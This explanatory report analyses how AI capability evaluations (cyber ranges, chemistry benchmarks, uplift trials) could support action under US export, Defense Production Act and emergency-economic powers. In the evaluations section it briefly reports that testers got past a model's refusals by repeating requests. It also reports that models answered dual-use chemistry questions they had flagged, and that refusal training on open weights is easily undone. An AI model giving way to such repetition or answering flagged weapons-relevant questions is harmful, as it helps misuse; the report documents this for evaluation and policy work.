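# Using AI capability evaluations under existing US national security powers

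## What an evaluation shows and what a legal power requires

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Since 2023, the US government and the companies that build the most advanced models have used these tests largely to look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Congress has not passed a law that specifies what must happen when a test finds such an ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal policy as relying largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers.

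An official who wants to restrict a model after a worrying test must therefore look for the power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The candidates include export controls, the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and government purchasing rules. Each has a trigger, the legal wording that the facts must satisfy before anyone may use the power. The problem became a practical one on 12 June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models worldwide.

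Findings are easy to confuse with determinations. A finding is the stated result of an evaluation, including its conditions and uncertainty. A determination is an official's formal decision that the facts meet the conditions a law sets for using a power. A tester can correctly report that a model finished a simulated attack in six out of ten runs before any official has made a determination.

### Kinds of evaluation

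The simplest kind of evaluation is a set of questions with marked answers. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, made one for chemistry, called DualChem, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. (CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute before 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) DualChem has 600 questions about processes that could be used for good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill. Even without that problem, a score measures knowledge, not whether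 somebody with that knowledge could make anything in a laboratory.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work alone. In cybersecurity the usual form is "capture the flag", where the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks that require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

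AISI also converts scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a given success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. By May 2026, the tasks were almost too easy for this measure to work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI publication, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Results like these can show that a model is very capable, but they can't distinguish it from one twice as good.

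Simulated network attacks, which testers run on "cyber ranges", require a model to combine skills, chaining dozens of steps across several machines as an intruder would. The score depends heavily on the model's tools and the limits on its steps, time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This matters legally because a restriction would normally name only the model. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave each agent a standard kit of attack tools, 150 steps for breaking into a web application, 500 steps for moving through the internal network behind it, and two hours per task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and performance was still improving at that limit.

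Human uplift trials measure how well people perform, commonly by giving one group an AI model and a comparison group only the ordinary internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual meaning of "uplift" as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, but avoids the word as its main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists several problems with these trials. Samples can be too small to show much. The comparison group also gets some AI help from the AI-written answers now in search engines, and its members can use commercial chatbots outside the study sessions. This would tend to make the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

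Uplift trials come closest to testing what worries governments, which is whether a model would help a real person do real damage, but they fit a legal decision rather badly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends rich description over formal hypothesis testing, on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs one unambiguous answer. That may be sound advice for learning how people use a model, but a legal determination is a go/no-go choice.

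Finally, testers examine the safeguards themselves by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Sometimes this takes no skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Models showed a related weakness on DualChem, where they often flagged a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it. FedScoop quotes Scale's research lead as finding no sign that they refused more when the risk was high and the benefit low.

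### Capability, safeguards and harm

Public argument about dangerous models tends to conflate what a model can do with its safeguards off, whether those safeguards hold, and how likely real harm is. Different tests address each question, and a strong result on one can accompany a weak result on another.

Government testers mostly want to know about raw capability. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. Those are the right versions to test if the fear is that somebody will steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a copy, but ordinary customers never use those versions.

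Customers get the model together with the company's filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts. These safeguards can improve or fail within days while the underlying model stays the same. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, a model's capability with safeguards off is roughly the capability the public gets. As AISI explains, filtering, monitoring and user bans all depend on control over access, and someone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse.

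The likelihood of harm also depends on who has access, what they want and how good the defences are, none of which a test of the model measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a sceptical argument that the alarm over Mythos may have been exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence about harm, although it covers only a couple of months. It is much weaker evidence about capability, because it might be due to safeguards or a lack of competent attackers as much as to any limit in the model.

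The three claims also point to different remedies. Tighter security for the weights reduces the risk of theft. A company can repair a flawed filter once someone finds the flaw. If the danger is a particular foreign buyer, the government can try to block that sale. An official who has only one alarming score does not yet know which of these problems it reflects.

### From test to order

Six steps lie between a test and a lawful restriction that stands up.

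1. Test: an evaluator runs the model under stated conditions.
2. Finding: the evaluator writes down the result, its conditions and its uncertainty.
3. Transfer: the finding reaches an agency that holds a relevant power.
4. Determination: the official whom the law names decides that the facts meet the trigger.
5. Order: the agency tells a company or person to do something or to stop.
6. Review: a court, Congress or the agency itself examines whether the order was lawful and whether the need for it persists.

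Several bodies share this work, and the ones that test are mostly not the ones that can give orders.

- CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, in the description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) sets out.
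- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, has the job of judging models against a classified cyber threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, issues binding directives on the defence of civilian federal networks.
- The Treasury administers economic sanctions, a division of labour that the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes.
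- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, has the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous.
- The White House coordinates the others, through offices such as the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only the President can declare a national emergency.

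Transferring evaluation results between agencies can take coordination as well as a channel. CAISI has a channel, the TRAINS Taskforce, through which specialists from other agencies give feedback on its tests. But in October 2026 a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A year earlier, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers, who worked at or with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had urged the government to write contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that it could act quickly when one arrived. They thought the administration's AI plan left open questions about which authorities would apply.

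A 2024 sanctions provision in the U.S. Code, *Confronting asymmetric and malicious cyber activities*, shows how exacting a determination can be. The President may impose sanctions on a foreign person once the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the heads of the Justice and State Departments, has determined that the person is responsible for, complicit in or knowingly engaged in significant cyber activities. Those activities must originate with, or be directed by, people located wholly or substantially outside the United States, and they must be reasonably likely to result in a significant threat to national security, or have materially contributed to one. A model's test score does not establish that a particular person is foreign or had any of these roles in such activities.

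Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also provides for a determination. The NSA's director decides whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. However, the determination leads to a voluntary arrangement for early government access, and the relevant section disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The determination therefore gives the director no power to issue an order.

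### One result beside the words of a statute

A British result shows the gap. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved at some stage of its training) had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Ten runs are not many. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range round a proportion from a small sample, runs between the two values of

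(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 10 the midpoint is 0.57 and the half-width 0.26, so the underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 31% to 83%. That range covers only the luck of ten draws on this one network, on the assumption that the runs were independent. It contains no allowance for how different other networks might be.

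The six complete runs show that the checkpoint can complete the attack without help, and one would have been enough. They are much weaker evidence for ranking models. GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60% that overlaps heavily with the Mythos checkpoint's interval. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). An official who wanted to restrict Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5 could not use the results from this range to justify treating them differently. There is some other evidence of a real lead, because the Mythos checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed that range before.

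The result overstates the model's real-world ability in some ways and understates it in others. The simulated networks were small and undefended, the model started with access to them, and it was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. However, AISI expected scores to keep rising with a larger token budget. After an earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs in April, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. The testers explicitly told the model to attack, so the result is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. AISI's account also does not show whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a customer who gave the same instruction.

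The emergency economic powers in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title let the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the President must first declare a national emergency over that same threat. AISI's result could help show that a threat is "unusual", since Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range. It doesn't help show a foreign source, because the model comes from an American company and the "attacker" in the test was a British evaluator working with permission. An official would need separate evidence of a foreign link, such as a hostile intelligence service trying to steal the weights or a criminal group abroad using the model through false accounts. That evidence would come from intelligence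 reports or the company's own logs rather than from a better cyber range.

The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* directs several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to jointly identify technologies that are "essential to the national security." A technology need not be dangerous to qualify. A model that finds software flaws faster than any human team might well be essential because of its value to defenders, and on that reading AISI's result is fairly good evidence. But an exporter needs to know whether the control covers the file of weights, the software around the model, or the answers that a paying customer in another country receives. AISI tested a particular checkpoint with a budget of 100 million tokens. The official would have to define a specific item based on that test, then identify a transaction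 that the law covers, such as a transfer of that item to a foreign person.

The same export provision requires the agencies to consider how the technologies are developing, and a restriction achieves little if a buyer can get the same help elsewhere. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had finished the same range. Open-weight models were further back. AISI later put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, followed an older Claude model's path to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. A full-length run with it cost roughly $46, against $85 for the Claude models it resembled. These figures suggest that restricting a single American model delays access to similar help by months at most, though AISI argues that those months are the time defenders have to prepare. AISI also warns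 that the lag, which it measured against models from before the Mythos jump, does not predict how soon open models will repeat that jump.

None of these laws requires an official to wait for a disaster. The sanctions provision covers activity that is only "reasonably likely" to result in a significant threat, and Egan and colleagues reasonably argue that waiting for comprehensive evidence could leave the country exposed. But acting early still requires a prediction about the facts the legal power depends on. If AISI had run the range a thousand times, the interval around 60% would have narrowed to about three points either side, but the official would have learned nothing more about foreign users, the item to control or the alternatives on sale.

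## Compelled reporting of test results under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The federal government has tried only once to legally require AI developers to hand over their test results. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The duty only required companies to report information to an agency, and it attached no consequence to a bad result.

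### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose two duties. Companies developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed about it. Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

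A developer had to report its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team testing. Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to misuse it, to find its flaws. The developer also had to describe any steps it had taken to make the model safer.

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on how to run these tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done in four areas:

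- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits for them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could copy or spread itself.

That list did not include chemical or nuclear weapons. The reporting requirement also covered only testing that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report. Section 4.2 did not explicitly require that test. In principle, this gave companies a small reason not to test, although they had plenty of other reasons to do so.

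### Who had to report

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order set reporting thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. BIS, the export control office, kept most of these thresholds in the permanent rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024).

| What the threshold applied to | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposed rule, September 2024 |
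|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | The same figure, left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in theory, in one data centre, with links of over 100 Gbit/s | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links of over 300 Gbit/s and no single-site condition |

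An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The proposed rule specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, a company could have counted this as one, halved its total, and avoided reporting a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster at the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the model threshold, so this cluster could in theory pass it in about 17 minutes.

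Developers seldom publish these totals, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and that training xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶, well above it. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order. But the duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI presumably owed the government a report while it was preparing the model. BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

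The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could do. The model had to perform strongly, or be easy to modify to perform strongly, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model with that ability met this requirement even if its safeguards blocked every dangerous request. In the proposed rule, however, the definition shaped only the questions that BIS would ask later. The duty to notify BIS began with "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what the model could do.

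Another part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Secretary defined such models, the order relied on computing power instead of cyber tests. It deemed a model to have those potential capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the size threshold.

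There is a decent case for using a computing threshold to trigger reporting. A company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, but it cannot test a model until the model exists. Two honest engineers should also get similar totals for the same run, while many capability evaluations are less consistent. However, the measure is crude, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and the total leaves out the tools and token budget that a model has in use. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to BIS's reliance on computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

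The threshold would not have required a company that trained a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations to report anything, even if the company found that the model gave real help to people making a pathogen. A company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have had to report every quarter, even with entirely reassuring results. Computing power seems a reasonable way to choose which companies to ask, but it would be a poor basis for restricting a model.

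### The information power in section 705

The developers' duty to report rested on section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. He can use these powers on "any person" if he judges the information "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the DPA and the rules made under it.

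That wording makes the power auxiliary to the President's other powers under the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. BIS has long used section 705 for such surveys, which typically cover employment, supply chains, finances and production. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Defense Department were preparing to survey roughly 500 manufacturing entities about obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America.

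Two of the section's conditions receive less attention. The President must issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency. The second condition could have complicated AI reporting, because some developers began giving another part of Commerce access for testing under voluntary agreements. A company might have argued that the government already had its results. BIS could have answered that a voluntary arrangement covers only what a developer chooses to share.

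Someone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for any company able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but the prison term and the government's ability to go to court are more serious. A judge can order a person to obey a subpoena and punish refusal as contempt, and the next section of the Act lets the President seek an injunction against anyone about to violate the Act.

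In return, a company can ask for its information to be treated as confidential. If it does, or if the President considers the information confidential, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Without this protection, few developers would willingly describe how they guard their weights. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company ran its tests or what the government concluded from them.

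The confidentiality rule's limits on sharing inside government are less clear. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a 1953 paragraph on files from the Korean War price-control office expressly barred disclosure to most other federal agencies. Congress removed it in 1992, and the remaining general rule does not mention agencies. If Congress spelled out a bar on sharing when it wanted one, BIS could probably pass an AI developer's results to, say, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons specialists. A cautious lawyer might still have wanted a presidential determination first.

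### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. The companies answered, so some compelled reporting took place. The confidentiality rule keeps their answers from the public, and neither the order nor the later proposal describes any action based on them.

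The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have turned this single survey into a permanent quarterly requirement. A company that was carrying out a covered training run, or planned one within six months, would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October. BIS would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to reply, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. It would also have had to confirm, for seven more quarters after its last covered activity, that it had nothing new to report.

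This schedule suits an industry survey much better than a warning system. Suppose a company finished a covered training run in late April and discovered in early May that the model could break into well-defended networks. If the company had not notified BIS of the run in an earlier quarter, its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if BIS replied with questions the same day, the answers might not arrive until mid-August. BIS could have asked for results sooner if it already knew about the run, but the rule did not require companies to report an alarming result when it appeared.

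The rule also applied only to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to people located in the United States. A Chinese developer working in China would not have to report anything, however capable its model was.

BIS expected compliance to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if all 15 companies the rule might cover had to report. It accepted comments until 11 October 2024. The proposal appears never to have become a binding rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinalised in mid-November. Two months later, the executive order it was meant to carry out had been revoked. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule imposes no duties.

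### Whether a survey power supports safety reporting

The legal dispute was over whether a power to study the industrial base could support a permanent safety reporting scheme. BIS argued that the defence industry would need these models, since makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable systems, in case it had to stimulate their development. BIS also said the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unreliable component in a weapon could kill people, and whether a hostile government could tamper with them.

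BIS then argued that the defence industry had to prepare because foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use a model's dangerous capabilities to develop weapons. Red-team results, in its view, would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures or ensure that adequate safeguards existed. This part of the argument has the weakest link to an industrial survey, because testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen reveals very little about what American industry can supply to the armed forces.

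Still, the government had some good textual arguments. The DPA defines national defence to include homeland security and "any directly related activity", which extends well beyond military equipment. Section 705 mentions reports and record-keeping, so Congress evidently had more in mind than one-off questionnaires. The 2003 sentence states that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that they are an example of what it covers and perhaps not its limit.

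An opponent would argue that, under the same section, information has to serve the administration of the DPA, and the Act's main tools are priority contracts and financial help for producers. If no result of a biological weapons test would lead the government to use either tool, it is hard to explain why administering them requires the information. The requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose beforehand also fits poorly with quarterly reporting that has no end date, and with a rule under which BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

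The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted a different mismatch: the order was partly a response to broader worries such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, but it relied on a "Cold War–era law" about the nation's defence. This objection has some force against the order as a whole, but much less against section 4.2, which required no information about discrimination or employment and whose testing topics were mostly conventional security concerns.

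Some opponents of AI regulation might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. This argument seems weak against the reporting duty alone, because BIS was asking at most 15 well-funded companies to submit reports. It would have been much stronger if BIS had used section 705 to make a model's release depend on BIS approving the answers, but the proposed rule did not do this.

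On balance, section 705 supports the January 2024 survey fairly well, at least for questions about computing power, security and military usefulness. It is less clear that the section supports a permanent scheme aimed at misuse by outsiders, though a court inclined to defer to the President on national defence might well have accepted one. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Priority orders under Title I

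If BIS had received an alarming test result, the DPA would have offered few ways to act on it. The Act's strongest powers over private companies are in Title I, which covers priorities and allocations. It lets the President require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.

The triggers concern need and supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must deem the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. The Act itself requires these further findings for controlling the general distribution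 of a material in the civilian market, but not for an ordinary priority contract.

A dangerous-capability finding could help justify some useful orders. If a model proved exceptionally good at finding software flaws, the President might require its developer to serve the agencies that protect power grids and federal networks before its commercial customers. He might also require a cloud company to give government testers priority for computing time. Both orders fit the purpose of Title I because they direct a company to supply something.

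Title I does not expressly authorize the government to forbid the release of a model, order a company to repair its filters or make it withdraw a service from the public. An official might try to reach the same result through allocation, by reserving so much of a model's capacity for the government that none remained for anyone else. But the scarcity finding would be difficult to make for the model itself, because a company can copy the weights at almost no cost and only the chips that run the model are scarce. Reserving a model for the government also would not affect weights that had already been stolen or published.

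A strong result on a cyber evaluation might even lead an official using Title I to do the opposite of what a safety regulator would choose. The better the model is at breaking into systems, the easier it is to argue that the government needs it urgently, and Title I addresses that need by increasing supply to defence users. Keeping the model from everybody else has to be justified under another law. A 2024 survey of other statutes looked at emergency, investment and secrecy powers.

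Title I may also become narrower. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would allow priority orders only in response to a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A finding that an AI model was dangerous would not meet that condition by itself. A President might try to rely on the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, if it were still in force. Executive Order 14110 cited that emergency for the rules on foreign cloud customers. An order concerning a model whose main danger was biological would need a different emergency.

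### The rescission and the Act's expiry date

According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office. That ended the instruction to collect developers' test results but did not change section 705 of the DPA. While the DPA remains in force, a President could order another survey of AI companies without congressional approval, and BIS already has the staff and procedures for one.

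Congress has been renewing the Act for short periods. Most of it expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). As of August 2026, the expiry date was 30 September 2026.

Congress then used a broader funding bill to extend the deadline by ten weeks. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes it from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate put its funding text into H.R. 6500, originally a bill about African trade, and the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows that the House took up that version with a division of extensions attached. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

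A longer renewal was still pending. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. At the end of October, the law firm Holland & Knight expected Congress to pass full-year funding, another stopgap or a mixture of the two before the December deadline, and thought a partial shutdown possible (*Beyond The Midterms*, Legal 500, 2026). Any of these packages could include another temporary extension of the DPA. The administration was still relying on the Act in October, in a plan to increase petrol and diesel production (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, CBS News, 2026).

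If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether section 705 still applied. The section gives the President the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the Act's expiry clause exempts only a few provisions, and section 705 is not one of them. An administration could rely on the two-year wording to survey AI developers during a lapse, but a company could refuse to answer on the grounds that the power had expired.

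## Emergency, investment and secrecy laws proposed for dangerous models

In July 2024, while the DPA reporting duty was still in force, the Institute for Law & AI published *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the government's existing powers over advanced models. Bullock and colleagues asked whether the government could track and license AI hardware, as well as the development and release of models, without a new statute. Their short answer was no, and they went through eleven groups of laws in detail, starting with the ones they thought most useful.

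Bullock and colleagues ranked the DPA, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) near the top. They thought an administration was unlikely to use foreign investment review directly against models or to use the Communications Act at all, and "somewhat unlikely" to use the Atomic Energy Act without new legislation. They did not cover the Invention Secrecy Act.

These ratings predict what an administration would try. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate its odds of winning in court because too much would depend on the details of the order. The ranking also assumes that the goal is a general licensing system. An official with one alarming finding about one model may need much less, so a law near the bottom of the list could still matter.

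In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, started from trade and investment. Massey concluded that the President has sweeping powers over dealings between American AI companies and foreigners, but that these powers do not apply where there is no such dealing, as when a foreign group downloads an open model without buying or investing in anything.

### Emergencies and foreign property under IEEPA

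IEEPA's first condition, a declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, is probably the easiest to meet. Massey reports that by March 2022 presidents had declared 67 emergencies that relied on IEEPA, of which 37 were still in effect. The President decides whether such an emergency exists. As Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government claims that no court can review that decision, and Congress can end an emergency against the President's wishes only with a veto-proof majority.

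IEEPA's harder condition is that the President may act only on dealings in property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest." A foreign customer's contract with a developer for paid access to a model probably meets this condition. An American hospital's subscription to the same model normally involves no foreign interest, so the President cannot restrict it under IEEPA. If a foreign fund owned shares in the developer, an aggressive official might argue that foreigners have an interest in everything the company owns, including the weights. But IEEPA would then cover most large American companies, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

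Where there is a foreign interest, the President can investigate, regulate or prohibit the use, transfer or export of the property. He could forbid a developer from sending weights abroad or selling access in a particular country. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that the government could require American companies to put a model through safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The government could impose this requirement without waiting for a bad result.

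The government has already used IEEPA to restrict some AI transactions. Executive Order 14105, from 2023, led to Treasury rules on American investment in China's AI industry, which took effect on 2 January 2025. As Massey sets out, the rules prohibit certain investments in companies developing AI systems that are exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences). The corresponding thresholds in the DPA reporting scheme are 10²⁶ and 10²³. Neither of the Treasury thresholds depends on the results of capability tests.

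Restricting remote services also has some precedent. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Treasury sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. However, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, a private notice that lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on one company. An administration that wanted to act within hours would therefore have a practical reason to prefer export controls, even if IEEPA covered the transaction better.

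### The Berman Amendment

Unlike export control law, IEEPA exempts trade in information and "informational materials". Under the Berman Amendment, the President may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit this trade, directly or indirectly. Congress wanted to keep books, films and news moving even between hostile countries. The exemption covers any format or medium, and the text lists examples such as publications, photographs and compact discs.

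It is unclear whether this protects an AI model. A model's weights, like a book, exist before anyone buys them. But no human can read them, and Bullock and colleagues observe, in discussing free speech, that weights control what a computer does and communicate nothing to a person. A model's answers are plainly information, but they do not exist until the customer asks a question, and the exception in the Treasury's sanctions rules is for "preexisting" materials, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A government lawyer could argue that the weights are not information and that the answers are not preexisting, and might win on both.

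A developer would reply that the amendment forbids indirect regulation too. A federal judge in Washington accepted this argument in *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), blocking a ban on new downloads of the video app partly because the ban would probably have regulated informational materials indirectly. A ban on access to a chatbot also cuts people off from information, but a chatbot writes most of its own material, while TikTok carried videos made by its users. Legion LegalTech, a company suing over the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, has argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. No appeals court appears to have settled the question for AI.

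The Act also exempts personal communications, but only if they transfer nothing of value. A prompt to a paid service does not fit that description well.

The Berman Amendment has exceptions for exports covered by the espionage laws and for some exports that older export control provisions restricted, including to stop the spread of weapons. An order restricting only a model's answers about weapons would be more likely to fit these exceptions than an order restricting a whole general-purpose model, whose customers mostly want help with code or correspondence.

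### The February 2026 tariff decision

On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the power in IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on that power to impose tariffs on most of the world after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits.

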